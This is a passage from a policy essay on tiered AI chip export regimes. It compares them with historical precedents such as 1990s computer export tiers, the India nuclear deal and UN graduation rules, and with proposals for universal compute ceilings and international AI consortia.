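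The first tier held 28 countries, mostly close allies, whose buyers needed no licence. The second held about a hundred, including most of Latin America, South Korea and much of central Europe. The third held some 50, including China, India, Russia and Pakistan. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. Countries in the fourth tier faced something close to an embargo.

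In July 1999 the government moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland from the second tier to the first. The three European countries had joined NATO that March, and Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before, so the promotions are about as consistent with judging countries by their conduct as by their alliances. The government moved Romania from the third tier to the second in 2000. In January 2001 it merged the first two tiers, which gave about a hundred countries the best status.

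It also kept raising the performance limits. For civilian buyers in the third tier, the limit went from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase.

Most of this had little to do with how the restricted countries behaved. Ordinary processors were getting faster, and a buyer could connect many cheap ones to build a powerful machine, so the old limits soon covered common business computers. Congress slowed the adjustment with a 1997 law that required exporters to give advance notice of many sales to the third tier. The law also made the president wait 180 days after telling Congress before raising the threshold for notice. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. In 2001, congressional auditors complained that the government had not adequately justified its latest relaxation of the limits.

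This precedent is encouraging because a tiered system did loosen within a few years. But it loosened because Washington gave up limits it could no longer enforce, and AI chips may stay hard to replace for longer than 1990s processors did. Promotion also did not protect countries from later rules. Brazil reached the top tier in 1999 and is now on the list of five, while Poland, promoted on the same day, ended up in the diffusion rule's middle group.

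### A cap that tightens by standing still

A fixed cap on AI chips becomes stricter every year even if nobody changes it. Suppose a country may own 50,000 chips and the leading cluster has 200,000 of the same kind. The whole country can then have 25% as much computing power as one leading developer. Suppose also that the computing power of leading clusters grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found roughly this rate, estimating that the performance of the largest machines doubled about every nine months.

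| | Leading cluster | Fixed cap | Fixed cap as a share of the leader | Cap indexed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 50,000 | 25% | 50,000 |
| After one year | 500,000 | 50,000 | 10% | 125,000 |
| After two years | 1,250,000 | 50,000 | 4% | 312,500 |

In general, if the cap grows by a factor of *h* each year and the frontier by a factor of *g*, the country's share after *t* years is

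25% × (*h*/*g*)^*t*

With a fixed cap, *h* is 1 and the share halves about every nine months. The share stays at 25% only if *h* equals *g*, meaning that the cap is indexed to the frontier.

Harithas shows the same effect in the diffusion rule by converting its cap into newer chips. An allocation of about 50,000 H100s would have covered roughly 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 GB300s. The number of chips falls because the Bureau set the cap in total processing performance, and 13,000 GB300s do about as much work as 50,000 H100s. A restricted country would have kept the same computing power while developers elsewhere bought far more.

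The ceilings for approved operators rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027, a 3.2-fold increase. If leading clusters grew 2.5-fold each year, they would have become 6.25 times as large in those two years, so even an approved operator's ceiling would have fallen by about half relative to them.

An indexed cap treats the restricted country better, but it weakens security. If the cap is 25% of a frontier that grows 2.5-fold each year, a restricted country is always about 18 months behind and can eventually build a cluster as large as any that exists today. This is acceptable if the privileged states only want to keep a lead, but not if they think any cluster above a certain size is dangerous, because the cap would eventually let every country exceed that size. A regime could stop raising the cap at that size, but it would then have to justify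 letting the leading states go further.

A fixed cap does not solve the security problem either, since developers keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware. An indexed cap also needs someone to measure the frontier. The leading companies know best how large their clusters are, but they would have a reason to underreport if reporting a larger cluster raised everyone else's cap.

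### When a sunset term does not end anything

The Export Administration Act, the law behind the 1990s computer controls, expired in August 1994, before the tiers existed. President Clinton declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force, and he and his successors renewed such emergencies year after year. Congress briefly revived the Act in 2000–01 but did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018, so American export controls ran mostly on emergency powers for more than 20 years. A sunset term achieves little if the government can continue the same restriction under another power.

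Members can also use a renewal to make a temporary restriction permanent, as those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 when its first 25 years ran out. A compute agreement could prevent this by allowing renewals only for a fixed period, and by requiring approval from a majority of the restricted states as well as a majority of all members. Its terms would have to be much shorter than 25 years, because a cap in the example above loses five-sixths of its relative value in two years.

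What happens if officials do nothing matters more than the expiry date. Under a sunset term, the restriction ends unless officials renew it, so those who want to keep it have to make the case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) did the reverse when it suspended a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. The relief expired on the set date, and the companies needed a new decision to keep it.

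### India: conduct, favour or both?

India is the best-known example of a country that got better treatment without meeting the usual condition. As a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could not normally buy reactors or fuel from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group's 45 members agreed to an exception for India alone.

India made real commitments in return:

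- It would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors.
- It would continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.
- It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.
- It would bring its export controls into line with the group's guidelines.

Supporters could also point to India's record of not selling weapons technology. Pakistan, where the head of the enrichment programme had sold technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, wanted similar treatment and didn't get it.

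Political favour also played a part. The United States wanted a partner to balance China, and several suppliers wanted to sell reactors. The group published no general test that another country outside the treaty could try to pass. India's good conduct may have been necessary for the exception, but there is no reason to think a smaller country with the same record would have received it.

In August 2018 the United States moved India into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. It usually expected countries in this group to belong to all four of the main export-control arrangements. India had joined three between 2016 and 2018, covering missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials. It had also applied to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China and some other members objected because India was outside the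 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States, the most powerful country making such classifications, promoted India despite these objections. Any regime that requires membership of such an arrangement for promotion gives the arrangement's existing members a veto.

Six years later the diffusion rule put India in its middle group, even though India was still in A:5. India is not on the November 2026 list, but Fedasiuk expects Washington to watch the country as it builds more data centres.

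### Published thresholds at the United Nations

The United Nations has a much more predictable process for deciding which countries leave its category of least developed countries, whose members get trade preferences and extra aid. Every three years, a committee of independent experts reviews them on income per person, health and education, and vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. At the 2024 review, the income threshold for leaving the category was $1,306 per person a year.

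A country normally has to pass two of the three thresholds at two reviews in a row, or have an income three times the income threshold. The UN's Economic and Social Council and General Assembly then consider the committee's recommendation, and the country usually has three more years to prepare. Eight countries graduated between 1994 and 2024, beginning with Botswana. Graduation can be delayed for good reason. In December 2004 the General Assembly decided that the Maldives would graduate, but a tsunami struck six days later and the country did not leave the category until 2011.

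Two of these features would suit a chip regime. Requiring two passes in a row makes a country less likely to move up because of one good year. The UN also sets a lower income threshold for entering the category ($1,088 in 2024) than for leaving it, so a country near the line doesn't keep moving in and out.

Countries that graduate from the UN's least developed country category lose benefits, so some would rather wait, and a notice period protects them. Promotion in a chip regime would bring more access, so notice would instead help countries facing a downgrade, much as the Montreal Protocol's grace periods gave developing countries time to adjust. To stop smugglers from stockpiling during the notice period, the regime could cap orders at the previous year's level.

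The UN experts also have an easier job than a chip regulator would. They have little to gain from keeping Nepal in a category for poor countries, and they can measure most of what they need from national statistics. It is harder to measure how well a country enforces export controls, and the state judging this may compete with that country.

### Can anyone rely on the conditions?

A country that judges its rivals can change the test they have to pass. In the November rule, the Bureau asserted that an older control had always covered chips in a data centre if a Chinese company rented most of the centre's computing power. Holland & Knight report that the Bureau advised companies that had read the control more narrowly to disclose their own violations, while Morrison Foerster call such claims about past arrangements contestable. A government that had based its national rules on the narrower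 reading would have found that, by the Bureau's account, those rules had never met the test.

A country may not know who decides whether it has met the conditions. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Malaysia could therefore satisfy the export-control officials it deals with and still face a rule from another part of the government. One safeguard is to fix the conditions on the day a country applies and let an outside panel decide whether the country has met them. Later changes would then affect only later applicants, except in an emergency.

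A fixed test helps less against political favour. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025 and planned to negotiate access country by country. Chipmakers announced major Saudi deals within hours, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Carnegie Endowment suggests that in such talks Washington might ask India to lower trade barriers, buy less Russian oil and gas, and crack down on chip smuggling and arms control violations. The first two have nothing to do with how safely India handles chips. Publishing every country's results on the same criteria, including friendly countries' results, would at least show where favour had outweighed conduct.

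The hardest problem is that a later government may abandon the rules. The diffusion rule lasted four months before a new administration dropped it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate that 120 nations had learned from the rule that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI, according to ABC News. But dropping the rule was also a reversal, even if most of those nations welcomed it. Any reform programme that takes more than four years will run through an American presidential election.

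This uncertainty affects whether reform is worthwhile. Suppose promotion is worth 10 to Indonesia, and it will make the necessary reforms only if it expects a benefit of more than 6. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington will honour the promise, the expected benefit is 5 and it won't reform, but at 80% the expected benefit is 8 and it will. A treaty or an act of Congress would raise that chance more than a regulation could. Partial rewards along the way would also help, such as a higher cap once the law passes and another increase after a year of prosecutions, because a later US government could then cancel only what Indonesia had not yet received.

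### The case against automatic promotion

The Carnegie Endowment wants a clearer path to the top tier, but it advises Washington not to specify exactly which reforms would earn promotion, in order to keep its bargaining power. If the conditions are public and promotion is automatic, the United States can't ask for anything more once a country has met them. Indonesia would consider that an advantage. But a government that gives up a powerful tool may reasonably want something in return, and if promotion has to be automatic, the privileged states may prefer a regime with no promotion at all.

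The security argument is more serious. A government can pass a model law and not enforce it, and smugglers can move to new countries. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the United States restricted chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. A country could meet every condition and become a smuggling hub within months. Demotion would come too late for the chips already sold, which are hard to recall.

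These are good reasons to test results as well as laws, for example by checking at random whether chips are still where their owners reported them, and to be able to suspend a country's new status quickly. They don't justify keeping the conditions secret, because a country can't improve its security to meet conditions it doesn't know. Washington also gains less from vagueness than it seems to if countries decide, like Indonesia in the example, that reform isn't worth the effort.

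A workable compromise might promote countries automatically after they pass two annual reviews, unless the privileged states object within, say, 90 days and give specific evidence to a panel. Those states could still block a country that had become a smuggling hub, but they could not hold one back to win trade concessions, such as a better price for American soybeans.

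## Does a tiered regime work if the lower tiers do not accept it?

Privileged states give something up when they offer restricted states promotion, payment or a vote on the rules, so they may ask whether they need those states' acceptance at all. One view is that a few suppliers can impose tiers because buyers have no comparable alternative. The other is that resentment pushes buyers towards rival suppliers and makes them poor partners in enforcement.

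In *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk argues that a country which builds on American chips, cloud platforms and models will face switching costs for decades. He also warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners as "vassals rather than stakeholders". The two claims are compatible, since resentment affects what a country builds next even when high switching costs keep it from leaving now.

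### How unwilling members weaken enforcement

A restricted country can undermine a regime without leaving it, because the regime depends on information that only people in that country have. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the remote access rule, foreign data centres are expected to check whether their customers have owners from China or other embargoed countries. Suppliers have to ask for the results, and American officials cannot repeat all these checks themselves.

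Suppose a regime covers 1,000 data centres and its inspectors can visit 100 a year. An operator who breaks the rules gains 1, and incurs a penalty of 3 if an inspector visits.

- If 900 operators willingly open their records, the inspectors can visit all of the other 100, so breaking the rules doesn't pay.
- If only 500 do, each of the other 500 has a 20% chance of a visit. The expected penalty is 0.6, so breaking the rules pays.

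With 300 unwilling operators, the chance of a visit is one in three and the expected penalty equals the gain. The regime could lose a lot of goodwill with no visible effect until the number passes 300, when the deterrent would fail for all the unwilling operators at once.

Washington may not be able to make up for a lack of cooperation with heavier penalties. In this example, any penalty above 10 would deter everyone even if nobody cooperated. But the heaviest penalty available to Washington is to stop selling chips, and the better a buyer's alternatives are, the less this threat deters it.

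### Where else could a restricted country go?

China is the obvious rival supplier, but it is short of computing power itself. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the journalist Rimjhim Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remotely used computing power could make up a quarter of China's total AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The estimate presumably assumes that China can keep renting. If China depends this much on machines abroad, it probably has few good chips to spare, although it could still send some to favoured governments.

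Chinese developers are only partly willing to rely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with 2027 as the target. Other large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. If V5 is a leading model, foreign buyers will have much better reason to think Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's, provided Huawei can make enough of them.

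Washington has also made the Chinese alternative riskier. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's, "risks violating" American export rules. It advised companies to confirm first that their supplier had the necessary authorisations. A Brazilian operator that wants to buy from both Huawei and Nvidia therefore has to worry that buying from Huawei will endanger its purchase from Nvidia. This pressure may well increase compliance without giving anyone a reason to think the rules are fair.

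Open-weight models are a nearer substitute for many purposes. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which observers saw as a major step towards closing the gap with the best proprietary models, and which costs much less to use. The diffusion rule's company allocations were meant to keep even approved companies from the middle group about twelve months behind the frontier. If open-weight models trail the frontier by less than that, a company in a capped country can download a better model than the rule would have let it train, so the cap withholds something only if they trail by more. A tax office can probably manage with a year-old model, but engineers defending a power grid against attackers who have the latest one may not.

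The Chinese open-weight models that offer this alternative may themselves depend on American hardware. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, stricter enforcement against China could leave open-weight models further behind the leading closed ones. That would affect everyone who uses them, including countries that have never been on an American list.

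Domestic chip programmes are the slowest alternative. Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration* quotes the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw as saying in February 2026 that ten semiconductor plants were complete or under way and that the first would soon begin commercial production. He added that engineers in India were designing two-nanometre chips, the most advanced kind. Designing such chips doesn't give India a factory that can make them.

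A country that wants to train a leading model still has no good replacement for American-designed chips, so the claim that a few suppliers can impose tiers is probably right for the next few years. The claim is already weaker for a country that mainly wants to run models. Each year of restriction also gives more customers a reason to try rival suppliers.

### Pax Silica

The United States has built a coalition around the AI supply chain. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Union joined in June, shortly after the European Commission adopted a plan to strengthen Europe's own chip supply, according to the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*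 (2026). India, another member, is also building its own industry.

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) observes that the United States seems to pick Pax Silica members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money. A country with nothing scarce to offer is less likely to be invited.

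The duties are light so far. On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. It calls the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor", reaffirms cooperation on enforcing each member's own policies, and proposes five working groups. It doesn't oblige anyone to supply computing power. For most members, the practical benefit is help with buying American AI products. The Atlantic Council reports that members will get "concierge" help with these purchases, but that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that will sell the products under a related export programme.

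Membership does not guarantee chips either, since a country can currently belong to the coalition and still be in a restricted class. Singapore was a founding signatory and also signed the November declaration. Four days later, the American rule requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore took effect.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), promises more equality but so far has not promised more computing power. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and China had become the first to approve the agreement.

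The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) describes the terms of the organisation China proposed. Any state may apply, with no stated criteria, and the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Members pay annual contributions and can leave on a year's notice. A council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 states ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then be enough. Cameroon and China would have one vote each, which would give both far more formal say than they have over American chip rules. China would presumably still have more influence than its one vote gives it, since it proposed the organisation, hosts it and has most of the technology.

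WAICO's functions include matching supply with demand among members, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development, but none of these obliges a member to provide chips. Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) points out that Cameroon's signature does not guarantee money, computing capacity or technology transfer, which will depend on programmes the members have yet to adopt. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that, at the organisation's first summit, an Iranian official was still asking for fair and affordable access to computing power.

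This fits the broader shift that *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) finds in Beijing's AI diplomacy, from infrastructure towards the norms and institutions that govern AI. Kazakhstan seems to have similar priorities. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (The Astana Times, 2026) lists helping to shape international standards as the first benefit, before technological cooperation and investment.

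WAICO's membership is weak evidence of a revolt against American tiers. Brazil and Indonesia signed in July, and *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026), an article sympathetic to the organisation, reports that Malaysia did too. All three are now among the five countries that the remote access rule singles out, but they signed four months before the rule existed, so they cannot have been reacting to it. Qatar has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, which suggests that some governments see the two as complementary. A country that joins both gives up little and keeps its options open, and neither signature shows which supplier it would choose if it had to.

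### Why the diffusion rule cannot settle the question

The diffusion rule's quotas would have been the best test of whether tiers work when the lower tiers do not accept them. But the US government dropped the quotas before any exporter had to comply, so no buyer ever reached one and had to choose between waiting, evading it and buying from Huawei.

The countries' later behaviour is also hard to interpret. The Atlantic Council reports that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all in the middle group, objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. All three have since joined Pax Silica, which could suggest that tiers can be imposed despite resentment. But they joined only after Washington had dropped the quotas, so their return to cooperation could also suggest that acceptance matters.

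### What early compliance can show

The remote access rule is a real test, but it has only just begun. Data centres that already serve the Chinese companies it covers have a grace period until 17 February 2027, and their operators can continue as before until then without breaking this part of the rule. According to WilmerHale, chips already in transit when the rule was published could still arrive under the old terms for another 30 days. Import figures for late 2026 will therefore include shipments under both the old and new terms.

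Licence applications will show little about acceptance, because a company with no good alternative would apply anyway. They will show that companies want American chips enough to apply for them, and whether officials can process requests from five countries at a reasonable speed. A fall in Chinese rental would be better evidence that the rule works, though it would not show whether host governments had helped willingly or only because they feared losing their supply.

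### Consent inside the leading state

A tiered regime also needs political support in the country that imposes it. Chipmakers lose sales when Washington restricts buyers, and they lobbied against the diffusion rule before a new administration dropped it. Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Nvidia has also signed open letters against restrictions on open-weight models. Rimjhim Singh notes that Nvidia could profit if Chinese models spread in the United States, because companies need hardware to run them. Many small American businesses like these models because they are cheap, so a ban on them would have opponents well beyond the chip industry.

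WilmerHale sees signs that government agencies are split over whether to issue the remote access rule at all. A company challenging the rule in court could also point out that the outgoing Congress described its bill on remote access, which never became law, as expanding the Bureau's authority.

The instability of American rules affects how restricted countries respond. A government that expects the rules to change within a few years has little reason to spend a decade building chip factories, but it does have reason to take cheaper precautions, such as finding a second supplier or writing software that runs on several kinds of chip. Unstable rules may therefore delay the most expensive rivals to Nvidia while encouraging many small steps away from it. The Atlantic Council makes a related point about Pax Silica, arguing that members have to see value in it "beyond the next three years".

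### Telling acceptance from lack of choice

The clearest evidence that the lower tiers accept the regime would be if Malaysian operators kept checking their customers on Washington's behalf even after Huawei began to sell chips as good as Nvidia's, in large quantities and without legal risk to the buyer.

Some conduct is already better evidence than compliance that a government accepts the regime as legitimate. It might keep a safeguard after Washington stopped requiring it, report a violation that American officials would never have found, or defend the rule to a neighbour that had nothing to fear from it. Hurd's distinction between self-interest and legitimacy still applies, since Singapore could do any of these things to earn a better tier. The evidence would be stronger from a country that had no chance of moving up.

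Researchers could also compare the five listed countries with similar ones that remain unlisted. If orders for Chinese chips grew at the same rate in both groups before November 2026 and much faster in the listed group afterwards, the rule would be the likely cause. The study would have to separate resentment from need, because a company that can't get a licence will look elsewhere even if it thinks the refusal was fair. The strongest evidence of resentment would be buyers who received their American licences promptly and still paid more for a Chinese alternative.

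## Could every country be held to the same limit instead?

A government that resents a lower tier might still accept a universal ceiling, a limit on computing power or AI development that binds every state equally, including the United States and China. Supporters of a universal ceiling argue mainly from safety, not fairness. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, want a limit that holds everywhere because developers in countries without one could catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

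### How the draft agreement would work

The draft bans training new models with more than 10^24 operations and requires approval above 10^22. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and they had published the weights of many of them, so no government could take those back. The draft would let people keep using these existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 operations.

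The draft enforces this by controlling the chips. At a realistic speed, the 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a banned run on unmonitored chips would be impractical.

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and register it. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. After that, members would have to:

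- update the register at least every 90 days;
- announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the agreement's technical body to approve it;
- accept continuous checks, which could include inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work;
- switch off chips if the technical body could not verify their use.

A fixed limit on computing power weakens over time, because each year developers need only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of ability. The draft therefore also restricts research into better AI chips and more efficient training of general-purpose models. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

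### What happens to countries outside it

Countries that stayed out could not normally buy chips or chip-making machines from members. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues note that members could stop this too. So the shared limit would still leave non-members as a restricted class.

The draft also authorises force. If there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence, a member may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, whether or not the country has joined. Sanctions and diplomacy come first except in emergencies, and other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. But that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack, so a non-member would have good legal grounds to object. Still,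 a country that stayed out of this agreement would not have the freedom that India had outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. This closes the loophole that North Korea used in the NPT, but Malaysia could then leave only by losing its AI data centres. The same clause would apply to the United States, though it is hard to see who would enforce it there. Scher and colleagues mention the option of having American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but Malaysia would have no such switch.

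### The powers of the United States and China

The agreement sets the same training limits for every member but gives members unequal power to run it. Its Executive Council acts by consensus, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it.

| Decision | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | An inspector from each must approve the run in writing at the site | Must report their own runs; approve nobody else's |
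| Thresholds and other technical rules | Each can veto a change | Have a representative in the division that defines restricted research |
| Amendments | Adopt them by agreeing with each other | Can recommend them and attend a review conference every three years |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Both must agree to each one | Can request one |
| Monitoring data | Receive all of it, unfiltered | Have no equivalent guarantee |
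| Sales of chip-making machines | Both must approve each sale | Need their approval |
| Regular budget | Pay for it | Pay nothing |

Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 5 × 10^22 operations. It would have to let the technical body examine its code and data, then wait for an American and a Chinese inspector to arrive and sign, and either could refuse. A company in Texas would face the same two inspectors, but one would work for its own government, and no Brazilian would inspect it.

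Since both powers must agree to an inspection of a suspected site, each could block one on its own territory. They would rely on their intelligence services to watch each other. Brazil could not block an inspection on its territory, and it would have less information to judge whether the two powers were keeping their promises. The amendment rules are also more unequal than the NPT's. The five nuclear powers can only block changes to the NPT, whereas here two governments could rewrite the agreement for everyone.

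Scher and colleagues defend the small council as a way to act quickly, and they point out that no agreement would work without the United States and China. They expect the council might grow, and they leave its final membership to negotiation. The need for both countries to take part explains why each would want to check the other, but not why both should have to approve a modest training run in Brazil, which the technical body could approve alone.

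### Who would write the rules?

Scher and colleagues also sketch a path to their agreement, as an illustration, not a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The two governments then exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Other countries can join later by using reporting formats the two have already worked out. By the time Indonesia entered serious negotiations, most of the technical choices might be hard to reopen.

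The existing US–China dialogue on AI could start such a process. The Institute for Progress wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines, which would not bind other countries but could easily become the template for an agreement that binds them too.

The mostly Chinese report from the World Internet Conference takes nearly the opposite approach. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations and equal opportunities for all countries to develop AI, and warns that technology blockades make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. If Beijing holds to these principles, it will find a council of two hard to defend to other developing countries, even though it would have one of the seats. But the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for sharing good practice and could not set a ceiling.

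### Limits that depend on what auditors find

A less drastic treaty would let developers cross a threshold if they could do so safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty in which using a certain amount of computing power triggers an audit instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model and how the developer guards against theft and manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

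This is a better offer than a fixed ban for a country that hopes to catch up, because a Brazilian developer with a safe model could keep developing it. But it gives the auditors a lot of discretion. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to test models reliably, and that changing a test's wording can change the result considerably. They quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

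It would also matter which countries had auditors. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. None is in Africa or Latin America, so unless the network expanded, foreigners would decide whether a Brazilian model was too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues say that global inequality is outside the scope of their paper.

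The proposals in their review start regulating at between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. The 16 unmonitored H100s in Scher and colleagues' plan would reach 10^21 in about 18 hours. An equal rule set at 10^21 would affect university departments almost everywhere, while one set at 10^25 would affect only a few companies in a few countries.

### Tiers inside a universal limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes mechanisms for a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would stop training runs above a revisable threshold. One possibility is a chip that performs a licensed number of operations and then stops until a central authority renews its licence. The authority could refuse to renew it if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited jurisdiction.

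The ceiling on training would apply to everyone, but access to chips would be unequal. Governments of chip-producing countries (the paper's examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) would divide production quotas among their manufacturers. An international council would classify buyers and help decide how many chips each could have, so that only "trusted actors" could buy powerful ones. Such a system could easily restrict Malaysia more than Poland, as American rules do now.

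The paper suggests that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations might convene this council. Kenya has a vote in the UN General Assembly but belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so it might have no say in how it was classified if either of those convened the council.

### One developer for everyone

Another way to treat countries alike is to let none of them build the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution with a monopoly on this work. Member countries would ban anyone outside the consortium from training models above a suggested threshold of 10^24 operations, and would make cloud companies enforce the ban. The consortium would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and build more capable ones only after proving the earlier ones safe.

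Every country could join, and members would share the benefits equitably. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which would be easy to share because copying them costs almost nothing. Later systems might automate much of the economy. Members would then need a formula for dividing the profits, and countries as different as Luxembourg and India would probably disagree about what it should be.

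Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how members would vote, so it is unclear who would control the consortium. They propose broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the research. The consortium would choose its staff by expertise, security checks and conflicts of interest, with international representation where possible. Most people with the necessary experience work for companies in a few countries, so those countries would probably supply most of the staff. The founding countries would also have an advantage, since Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the ban beginning in the United States and a small group of other countries before becoming a treaty.

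Control would matter more under a consortium than under a plain ban, because a successful consortium would own advanced AI that every member wanted and none could legally build itself. Under a ban, nobody would have advanced AI to withhold. The consortium would resemble the nuclear fuel bank, except that countries would also have to give up enrichment. Members would gain little know-how, because researchers could not work on similar projects after they left. A Kenyan engineer, for example, could not use the skills on a similar project in Kenya.

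Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the facility somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A neutral host would help, but the consortium would still need chips from the usual suppliers. Having several sites in different countries might be safer for the smaller members. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider this option, but warn that it would make security harder.

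### Does an equal limit treat countries equally?

An equal limit can preserve an unequal starting position, since the draft agreement lets companies keep their older, larger models. Open weights reduce this advantage, because a Brazilian company could download some of the large models and adapt them within the limit. Better training methods also help. At the current rate of improvement, about three years of progress would let a training run at the limit of 10^24 operations match GPT-4, which took 20 times as many. A newcomer could therefore build a useful model, but not one that matches the leaders' best.

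Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as evidence that states will accept limits below what they already have. The treaty made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But it allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Setting the same limit for every country would avoid that insult, but it would not remove the advantage of those that started earlier.

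The limit would also bind countries that have never come near it. Kenya, for example, would need an agency to monitor researchers in related fields, punish banned research and report to the technical body. If Kenya later wanted its own chip factory, the United States and China would both have to approve the sale of the chipmaking machines.

### Choosing between a ceiling and tiers

A universal ceiling is clearly fairer in one way than the conditional chip clubs, because the leading states accept a limit themselves. But Trager and colleagues' certification plan gives states without advanced AI industries more voice than the draft agreement does, because it includes board seats for them. A ceiling could compare well with feasible alternatives and still fail the tests of voice and appeal.

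Tiers are much quicker to set up than a common ceiling, because one government or a few chip producers can start alone. A ceiling needs the agreement of the United States and China, the two governments with the most to lose. Once both had agreed, though, other countries might join faster than they would join a tiered club, because they would not have to choose between the two.

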